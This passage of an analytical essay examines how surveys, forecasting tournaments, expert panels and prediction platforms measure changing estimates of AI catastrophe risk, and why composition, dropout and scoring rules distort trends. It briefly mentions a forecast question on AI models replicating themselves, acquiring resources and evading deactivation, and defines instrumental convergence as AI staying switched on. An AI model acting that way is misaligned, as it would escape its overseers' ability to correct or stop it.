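The people who answered in February 2026 were attending a small summit for leaders in the field. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or higher. They were not a random sample of a larger population, and the organisers noted that publishing only the answers of those who consented added a further bias. If the same answers had come from a random sample, the 95% interval for the mean would run from about 28% to 40%.

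When the results appeared, several readers disputed that they showed what safety leaders think. One researcher estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The researcher said the organisers had invited people who partly shared a set of ideas, given them memos by the most prominent advocates of those ideas, polled them, and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders.

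An organiser replied that an event about existential risk will naturally attract people who take it seriously, and doubted that the memos had much influence, because many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading them. That reply seems fair for the probabilities. The complaint is strongest for the survey's questions about which risks deserve more resources, because the memos mainly concerned that subject.

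A different critic said such a summit might miss or under-represent MIRI, campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of safety, and people with the outlook common at Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of those five groups had been decently represented. A broader guest list could have raised or lowered the average, because MIRI staff have given far higher estimates than most others in the field and academics tend to give lower ones. Another reader pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far off rarely become safety leaders, and that those who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

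These objections are serious for measuring the level of concern among safety workers, but a biased guest list would be tolerable for measuring a trend if the bias stayed the same. The summit was also held in 2023, and if its organisers asked those attendees the same question, the answers would be a far better starting point than any of the surveys in the table. Even then, the organisers choose the guests each time, and the critics argue that their choices reflect which ideas are in favour, so the bias could change between summits.

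### How fast the field turns over

The entrants' share is the easiest part of the formula to estimate roughly. By one count, AI safety organisations had about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and 100 in other work in 2022, and about 600 and 500 by 2025. If everyone in the original 400 positions had stayed, newcomers would fill 700 of the 1,100 positions, or 64%. Any departures among them would make the share higher.

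The count leaves out academics and company researchers who work on safety without the label, and one reader noted that it seriously undercounted their own research centre. It may also include policy institute staff who mostly do other things. The 2022 figure comes from an older list, so better counting could explain part of the growth. But these errors would have to be very large to bring the entrants' share below a third.

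If newcomers make up 64% of the field, a ten-point gap between them and veterans would move the field's average by 6.4 points. If veterans had become five points more worried, but newcomers were about eight points less worried than them, the average would not show the increase.

Technical research also fell from 75% of positions in 2022 to about 55% in 2025, because policy, governance and advocacy grew much faster. Training programmes bring more people into the field. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to complete research fellowships alone in 2026, about twice the number of positions counted the year before, though many fellows will not stay.

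Surveys of neighbouring communities show how much a pool of respondents can change. LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, holds an occasional census of its readers. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists 166 responses in 2009, 3,083 in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023. Averages from 2016 and 2020 would come from groups that had little in common besides the website. Screwtape, who ran the 2023 census, also had it advertised in different places to see how many responses each one brought in, so the mix of respondents that year partly reflects where the links appeared.

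Respondents' mean age can be used to test for turnover, because in a closed group it rises by a year every year. *2022 Survey Results* reports that the censuses from 2009 to 2014 all found a mean age of 27, and that it had reached only 28 by 2016. If the same people had kept answering since 2009, it would have been about 34. The census write-up compares the community to a college campus, where the average age hardly changes because new students replace the old ones. In 2023 the mean was 30.5, and about 65% of respondents said they had not taken an earlier census. Some of them may have been reading the site for years, so this figure estimates the share of respondents who were new to the census, not the share of readers who were new to the site.

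### Whether newcomers raise or lower the average

Knowing how many people have joined the field doesn't help much unless we also know what they believe. The obvious argument is that people join because they are worried. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone has a strong reason to change careers, and someone who thinks the danger is negligible usually doesn't. If so, growth would raise the field's average estimate, or at least keep it high, even if no individual's estimate changed.

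The Harvard audience fits this. Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people had already heard about the arguments and how high they put the risk before the talk. If newcomers to the profession are like the newcomers in that audience, they won't lower the profession's average estimate. But attending a free talk is much easier than changing jobs, and people can do it out of curiosity alone.

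As work in a field becomes a normal career, the field also attracts people for ordinary reasons. A policy specialist may take a job at a think tank because it has an opening, and safety organisations hire some finance and legal staff from outside the community. A machine-learning researcher may find a safety problem technically interesting while sharing the views of mainstream colleagues, whose mean estimate in the 2023 ESPAI was 16.2%. If the newcomers had that same mean and veterans had a mean of 34%, the newcomers would lower the field's average by about 11 points.

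*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides evidence on how people in mainstream AI differ from safety researchers. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and received 111 replies (10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5 and did not give probabilities.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
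|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from the safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Field's abstract instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term. The respondents least familiar with the terms were also the least concerned, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

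The data only weakly support the view that ignorance is the main cause of the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Safety researchers made up roughly 9% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They know the term and worry about the risk because of their work, and a small group like that can produce much of a weak correlation. Field also had everyone read a short passage, either a warning about dangerous technology or a neutral article. Opinions hardly changed, though one would expect them to if ignorance were the main cause.

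At Harvard, by contrast, about an hour of talk and discussion did change estimates. People who had previously heard only a little raised theirs by 12 points on average, compared with 3 points for those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Social pressure could explain some of this, since the audience had just listened to a persuasive speaker. But if newcomers to the safety field respond the same way, they may start with fairly low estimates and pick up the prevailing ones over their first months. If that adjustment happened between two later surveys, it would count as stayers changing their minds, even though it came more from joining a community than from news about AI.

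People who leave also shape the average. A comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, based on larger surveys of effective altruists, notes that global poverty ranked slightly ahead of AI risk in the whole sample, but that highly engaged members gave more priority to causes focused on the long-term future. Involvement may persuade people, or those who aren't persuaded may leave. Either would produce the same pattern in a single survey, but in the formula, persuasion raises the stayers' part, while the departure of unpersuaded people raises the leavers' part.

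The 2021 breakdown by employer is the closest thing to a comparison between generations. Staff at MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field, founded in 2000, gave a mean estimate of 80%, compared with about 21% at OpenAI, founded in 2015. This is consistent with newcomers being less worried than founders, but it is weak evidence because MIRI has a distinctive view of the problem that it may pass on to recruits, and its five respondents may not all have been veterans.

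In 2017, the 2021 survey's organiser predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the survey's first question. Among those who answered in 2021, 11 of 19 (58%) did. The organiser attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field since 2017, but also acknowledged that the original prediction may have been wrong. The prediction can't substitute for a 2017 survey because it was only a guess about researchers' views.

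There is good evidence that outsiders are less worried than safety researchers, but little evidence that people who join the field are less worried than those already in it. People don't join at random, so newcomers may not share the views of outsiders in general. No published survey of the safety field appears to split catastrophe estimates by years of experience, a breakdown that would test this directly.

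### The parts nobody can fill in

The mean was 23% in 2020 and 34% in 2026. Setting aside the different questions, very different explanations for that 11-point rise fit the formula. The table's illustrative assumptions are that 60% of the later respondents were newcomers and that those who left had the same views as those who stayed.

| Possible history | Veterans in 2020 | Veterans in 2026 | Newcomers in 2026 | Overall mean in 2026 |
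|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone ended up equally worried | 23% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| Only the membership changed | 23% | 23% | 41% | 34% |
| Veterans became alarmed, newcomers were calmer | 23% | 43% | 28% | 34% |
| Veterans became calmer, newcomers were alarmed | 23% | 18% | 45% | 34% |

The published averages fit all four equally well. To choose between them, a compiler would need figures that mostly don't exist.

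| Part of the formula | What is available for the safety field |
|---|---|
| Change among stayers | Nothing. No organiser has published matched answers from two of these surveys. |
| Entrants' share | Roughly 64% or more of positions between 2022 and 2025, but unknown for the respondents to any survey |
| Entrants' mean | Nothing |
| Leavers' share | Nothing for the field. One large training programme reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. |
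| Leavers' mean | Nothing |

The only hint about how stayers' views changed is that 69% of the 2020 respondents said they had become less inclined to expect a sudden takeover by a single superintelligence. That figure relies on respondents' memory of their earlier views and covers only one route to disaster, so it can't be used to work out how much stayers' overall estimates of catastrophe changed.

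Organisers could fill several of the gaps by adding one question that asks what year respondents started working on AI safety. In 2026, anyone who had started by 2020 would count as a veteran, and the difference between the veterans' mean and the overall 2020 mean would show how far the average had moved without the newcomers. In the example with 100 veterans, 300 newcomers and 40 leavers, the veterans' mean is 35% and the overall 2020 mean is 24.3%, a rise of 10.7 points. Only 5 of those points come from veterans changing their minds, and the other 5.7 come from unworried people leaving. Separating the two effects requires the same people's earlier answers, which a panel collects.

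## Following the same forecasters over time

A panel removes the composition effect only if the organiser compares the people who answered both times, rather than everyone in the first wave with everyone in the second.

Dropout is harder to avoid. Zhang and colleagues contacted 352 people from the 2016 survey again, and only 84 replied. Organisers can check part of the problem using the first answers of those who left, which they already have. If those answers were similar to the first answers of those who stayed, the starting point is probably representative. The two groups' views may still have changed differently, since some people may have left because they no longer found the subject worrying.

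Taking part can also change people's views. Someone who had never thought about human extinction before the first wave may read about it before the second. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning and can test for it by asking a new sample the same question in the later wave. If the panel averages 12% and similar newcomers average 9%, the three-point gap must come from conditioning, dropout or chance. Nobody appears to have published such a test for catastrophe estimates.

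Panellists may also want to look consistent. A person who said 5% last year may hesitate to say 30% now, and the panel will then understate how much opinion has moved. This pressure is presumably strongest on people who gave their estimates publicly. It can't be overwhelming in anonymous surveys, because members of the public almost entirely abandoned their first answers when Ezra Karger's team showed them example odds.

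### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented group of repeat forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The group included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Hadshar's summary swaps the two numbers). Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

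Participants first gave forecasts privately, then debated them in teams and revised them. The comments that teammates found most useful won cash prizes. The table gives the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In the tournament, extinction included a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts at the start | 0.5% | 6% |
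| Final forecasts | 0.38% | 3% |
| Final forecasts of the people who answered the closing survey | 0.225% | 2% |

The gap between the groups' estimates shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, nearly all because the experts lowered theirs. The ratio between the estimates fell only from 12 to about 8. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the experts may have been persuaded by the arguments, or reassured by news that more people were paying attention to AI safety. The convergence is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, but he didn't want to put much weight on it.

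At one point in the same interview, Karger recalls the AI figures as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, which match the final medians for extinction from any cause. Anyone who copied 6% as the experts' final estimate for AI would wrongly conclude that the debate hadn't changed their estimate.

The last two rows of the table use the same answers, except that the bottom row leaves out people who didn't answer the closing survey. That omission alone lowers the superforecasters' median by about 41%, whereas the whole debate lowered it by 24%. If the organisers had gone back a year later and reached only the people who answered the closing survey, and none of them had changed their minds, comparing their median with the full group's earlier median would still have shown a large fall in worry.

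Dropout was also uneven, with 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts leaving before they had completed all four stages. The final medians cover 88 superforecasters, although only 72 finished, so they must include the last answers of some who dropped out. Including those answers keeps the group nearly constant, but it may understate how much those who stayed changed their forecasts.

### Why the debate moved so few people

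Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find it puzzling that participants who were carefully weighing evidence would not materially change each other's views. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where no result will embarrass them soon. In support, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

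Some participants had more mundane explanations. Participants had dozens of questions to discuss in written comment threads, and many had lost energy by the time the superforecasters and experts met. One superforecaster thought the discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Karger describes exchanges in which an expert cited Toby Ord's estimate, a superforecaster asked why anyone should defer to one philosopher, and neither changed their mind.

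These explanations could all be partly right. A more structured attempt in 2023 had little more success. Rosenberg and colleagues asked 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts to spend eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to one another, including on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments made during the project.

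Both projects tested the effect of argument, not of events. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Although the 2023 project's sceptics included nine superforecasters, it can't serve as a second measurement because the organisers chose them for their scepticism.

The 2023 project did produce something useful for later comparisons, which is a record of how people expected to revise. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they should lower it very slightly if it doesn't happen, to about 0.09%, because

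0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

A consistent forecaster can't expect to become more worried on average, because a likely small fall in their estimate offsets an unlikely large rise. If a panel's estimate rises in wave after wave, either its members keep meeting unpleasant surprises or they react too slowly to each one. With a record of how people said they would revise their estimates, a compiler can check in 2030 whether they did.

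Nobody appears to have published a re-survey of the whole tournament group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the answers from 2022 but doesn't collect new ones. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. One was whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

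A surprise of that size might have led some superforecasters to reconsider the danger from AI, but we can't tell from their 2022 answers whether it did. We can't infer new answers from the scores either, because the correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, with no sign that better forecasters had been more or less worried.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

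The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025 and plans to continue until 2028. At its launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Each survey wave has a theme. The first three covered general AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, and later ones covered robotics, the economy, security and AI research.

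The eighth and ninth waves, in spring 2026, matter most for catastrophe estimates, but most of their questions are about something else.

| Question | Asked | What it measures | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale | Summer 2025 and April–May 2026 | Size of the impact, good or bad | Mean level 7.86, then 8.06 |
| Year in which most panellists will agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Timeline | Median 2050 |
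| An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | May–June 2026 | Milder harm | Median 62% |
| Two more of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, given rapid AI progress | May–June 2026 | Political harm | Median about 25% |
| AI-related deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | May–June 2026 | Catastrophe | Median 2% given slow progress, 10% given rapid |

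Only the first of these has results from two dates, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports. Despite the paper's title, the repeated question was not about timelines. Panellists divided their probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans.

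The analysis matched 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times. Over nine months, the experts' mean rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The 264 are about two thirds of the experts and superforecasters on the panel at its launch, and the forecasts of the other third may have changed differently.

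Matching forecasts by participant also shows changes that partly cancel out in an average. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. A repeated cross-section would have shown the small net rise but not that about a quarter of the group had substantially changed their minds.

These results don't show that the panel became more worried, because the scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good or bad. A panellist who came to expect AI to cure most diseases would raise their forecast as much as one who came to expect a takeover. Comparing AI to electricity or agriculture doesn't imply a catastrophe, and 57.5% of the experts in the same wave expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

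The organisers appear to have asked the catastrophe question only once, in the ninth wave. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1% and 5% if it progresses rapidly. The organisers also asked about a catastrophe from any cause, and the median forecast for 2100 was 15% assuming rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

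The outcome is nearly the same as the tournament's definition of catastrophe, and the dates are identical, so the two projects are roughly comparable. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reports the superforecasters' medians from the 2026 wave, which apparently aren't tied to a scenario.

| AI catastrophe, superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
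| LEAP, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The estimate for 2030 rose tenfold even though the time remaining had halved, while the estimate for 2100 hardly changed. People would give answers like these if they thought the danger had moved closer without becoming much larger overall. But nobody has published matched answers from superforecasters who took part in both projects, and the 2030 medians are so small that a few people could have moved them. (The forum writer describes the new figures as higher than in earlier waves of the same survey, but probably means the tournament.)

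Experts' estimates, by contrast, seem to have fallen, but differences in who was surveyed could explain the whole change. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% by 2100, whereas LEAP's experts gave 10% even when they assumed rapid progress. If each of LEAP's experts considers rapid progress the most dangerous case, their median without any assumption about progress can't be above 10%. However, LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, while the 12% came from AI experts alone.

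The ninth wave closed on 10 June 2026, three months before Jacob Coxon's resignation set off the public alarm. If the organisers ask the same experts the question again in the same words, comparing each expert's answers will show whether the alarm and the events around it changed experts' minds or only led some of them to speak up.

### Vote shares that looked like probabilities

LEAP's first report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In November 2025, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the question had instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, in December 2030, as the best match for reality.

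A predicted vote share isn't a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that 70% of panellists will choose slow progress and 30% will choose rapid progress. The expert's correct answer for the rapid scenario is 30%, even though they see no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Similarly, a candidate whom an election forecaster expects to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

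The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed the report's wording. The corrected report states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. The experts' answers stayed the same, so a compiler who quoted the report before and after the correction should not record a revised forecast.

The error would matter if someone combined the catastrophe estimates for slow and rapid progress into one overall number. That calculation needs the probability of each scenario, and the 28% and 23% could be mistaken for such probabilities, but they are forecasts of other people's opinions rather than of AI progress. It is safer to report the estimates for each scenario separately.

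### People who revised their own estimates

When the same person publishes estimates on two dates, a change in who was asked can't explain any difference between them. The person may have seen new evidence, changed their method or changed what the number refers to. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how strong new evidence would have to be to explain the whole difference. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

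| Forecaster | Earlier | Later | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 5% (2021) | Over 10% (2022) | At least 2.1 |
| Dan Hendrycks | 20% (2021) | 80% (2023) | 16 |
| A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum | 3.38% (2025) | 17.42% (2026) | 6.0 |

Carlsmith's revision is the cleanest. He attached the new figure to the same outcome and the same deadline, 2070, so a change of definition is unlikely. He gave a new total without new values for his six factors, which leaves open what changed. It needn't have been much. Raising each of the first five factors by about a seventh gives

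74% × 91% × 46% × 74% × 46% × 95% ≈ 10%.

None of those changes would look dramatic by itself. He could have made them after new developments in AI or after thinking further about the argument.

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is a much harder case. His two figures are often presented together as a striking change of mind, but neither has been traced to a primary source, so it is unclear what outcome and time horizon they refer to. If he recalled the 20% in 2023 rather than giving it in 2021, it shouldn't be treated as a 2021 estimate. For new evidence to explain the whole change, the evidence from those two years would have to be 16 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was not. That is possible, but a compiler should first check whether the second figure used a broader definition of catastrophe or the first was a casual guess.

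The forum writer is the same one who reported the superforecasters' medians, and published enough detail for a full decomposition. In 2025 the writer multiplied probabilities for a chain of claims about AI to get an "inside view" of 37.5%, then discounted it for several reasons, including the superforecasters' low estimates and the many failed prophecies of doom in history. The result was 3.38%. A year later the inside view had risen to 42.22%. The writer now considered the old discounts a mistake and replaced them with a simple average that gives 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88% by 2050:

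0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Applying the new method to the old inside view gives 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 37.5%, or about 15.5%. The change of method therefore added about 12.1 points and the change in the inside view only 1.9. This split depends somewhat on which change is applied first. If the old discounts multiplied the odds, as Bayes factors do, the new inside view under the old method would have given about 4.1%, a rise of 0.7 points. New views about AI therefore account for between a twentieth and a seventh of the total rise, depending on the order.

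Rapid progress in AI agents and in mathematics raised the writer's inside-view estimate, but the writer became more hopeful about one link in the chain because minor AI incidents had drawn attention before anything irreversible happened. The writer says plainly that the year's events did not make them five times as worried, though someone who saw only the two headline figures would reasonably assume so.

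Dated pairs like these are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to publish a new estimate when it has changed. Ord's 2024 talk is one of the few public reports of little change. A collection of published revisions will therefore exaggerate how often people change their minds, and probably by how much. To avoid this, a compiler would have to choose people from a list of everyone who gave an estimate in some earlier year, then ask all of those chosen for a new one.

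### Prediction platforms

On a platform such as Metaculus, the wording of a question usually stays fixed for years while the forecasters change, whereas a list of revisions follows the same people but the wording can change. Alarming news can draw worried newcomers to a Metaculus question just when someone comparing estimates wants to know how the news affected opinion.

The forecast on a single Metaculus question about AI extinction has not been traced over time, and the published figures are easy to misuse. Hadshar's comparison with the 2022 tournament lists Metaculus figures of 1.9% for extinction through AI by 2100 and 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, as of March 2026.

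The later question, which produced the 5%, covers every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and pandemics, so the two figures don't show that the crowd's 1.9% estimate for AI more than doubled. That estimate could have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

Even a complete path would need careful reading, because nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Suppose a platform uses the Brier score, which penalises forecasters by the squared distance between their forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster enters probability *p* and humanity survives, the penalty is *p*². If humanity dies out, the penalty would be (1 − *p*)², but nobody will be there to record it. For someone who believes that the true risk is *q*, the expected penalty that anyone will ever see is

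(1 − *q*) × *p*².

This is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever the value of *q*. A user who cares only about points does best by entering the lowest number the site allows, even if they expect the world to end. Betting for money has the same problem, since a winning bet on extinction never pays out.

Many users presumably answer honestly anyway, and a constant bias would not affect the trend. But the bias will change if the mix of users does. Newcomers who join during an alarm may care more about expressing their concern than about points. They would then raise the aggregate both because they are more worried and because points influence their answers less.

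The tournament's organisers tried to get round the problem with reciprocal scoring. For questions that ran past 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the organisers rewarded accurate predictions of those answers. The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers most accurately had a median forecast of 0.088% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

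These lower figures deserve extra weight if people who predict others well are also better at predicting the world. But Hadshar mentions that superforecasters may have predicted one another well because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Reciprocal scoring also doesn't directly test a participant's own estimate, so it can't show who was right about extinction.

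Each user's forecast history on a question, with names removed, is the most useful data a platform could publish for measuring a trend. A compiler could then keep only the people who forecast both before and after some event, and leave out old forecasts that were never revisited. Those users would form a panel without any recruiting, although it would include only people interested enough to come back.
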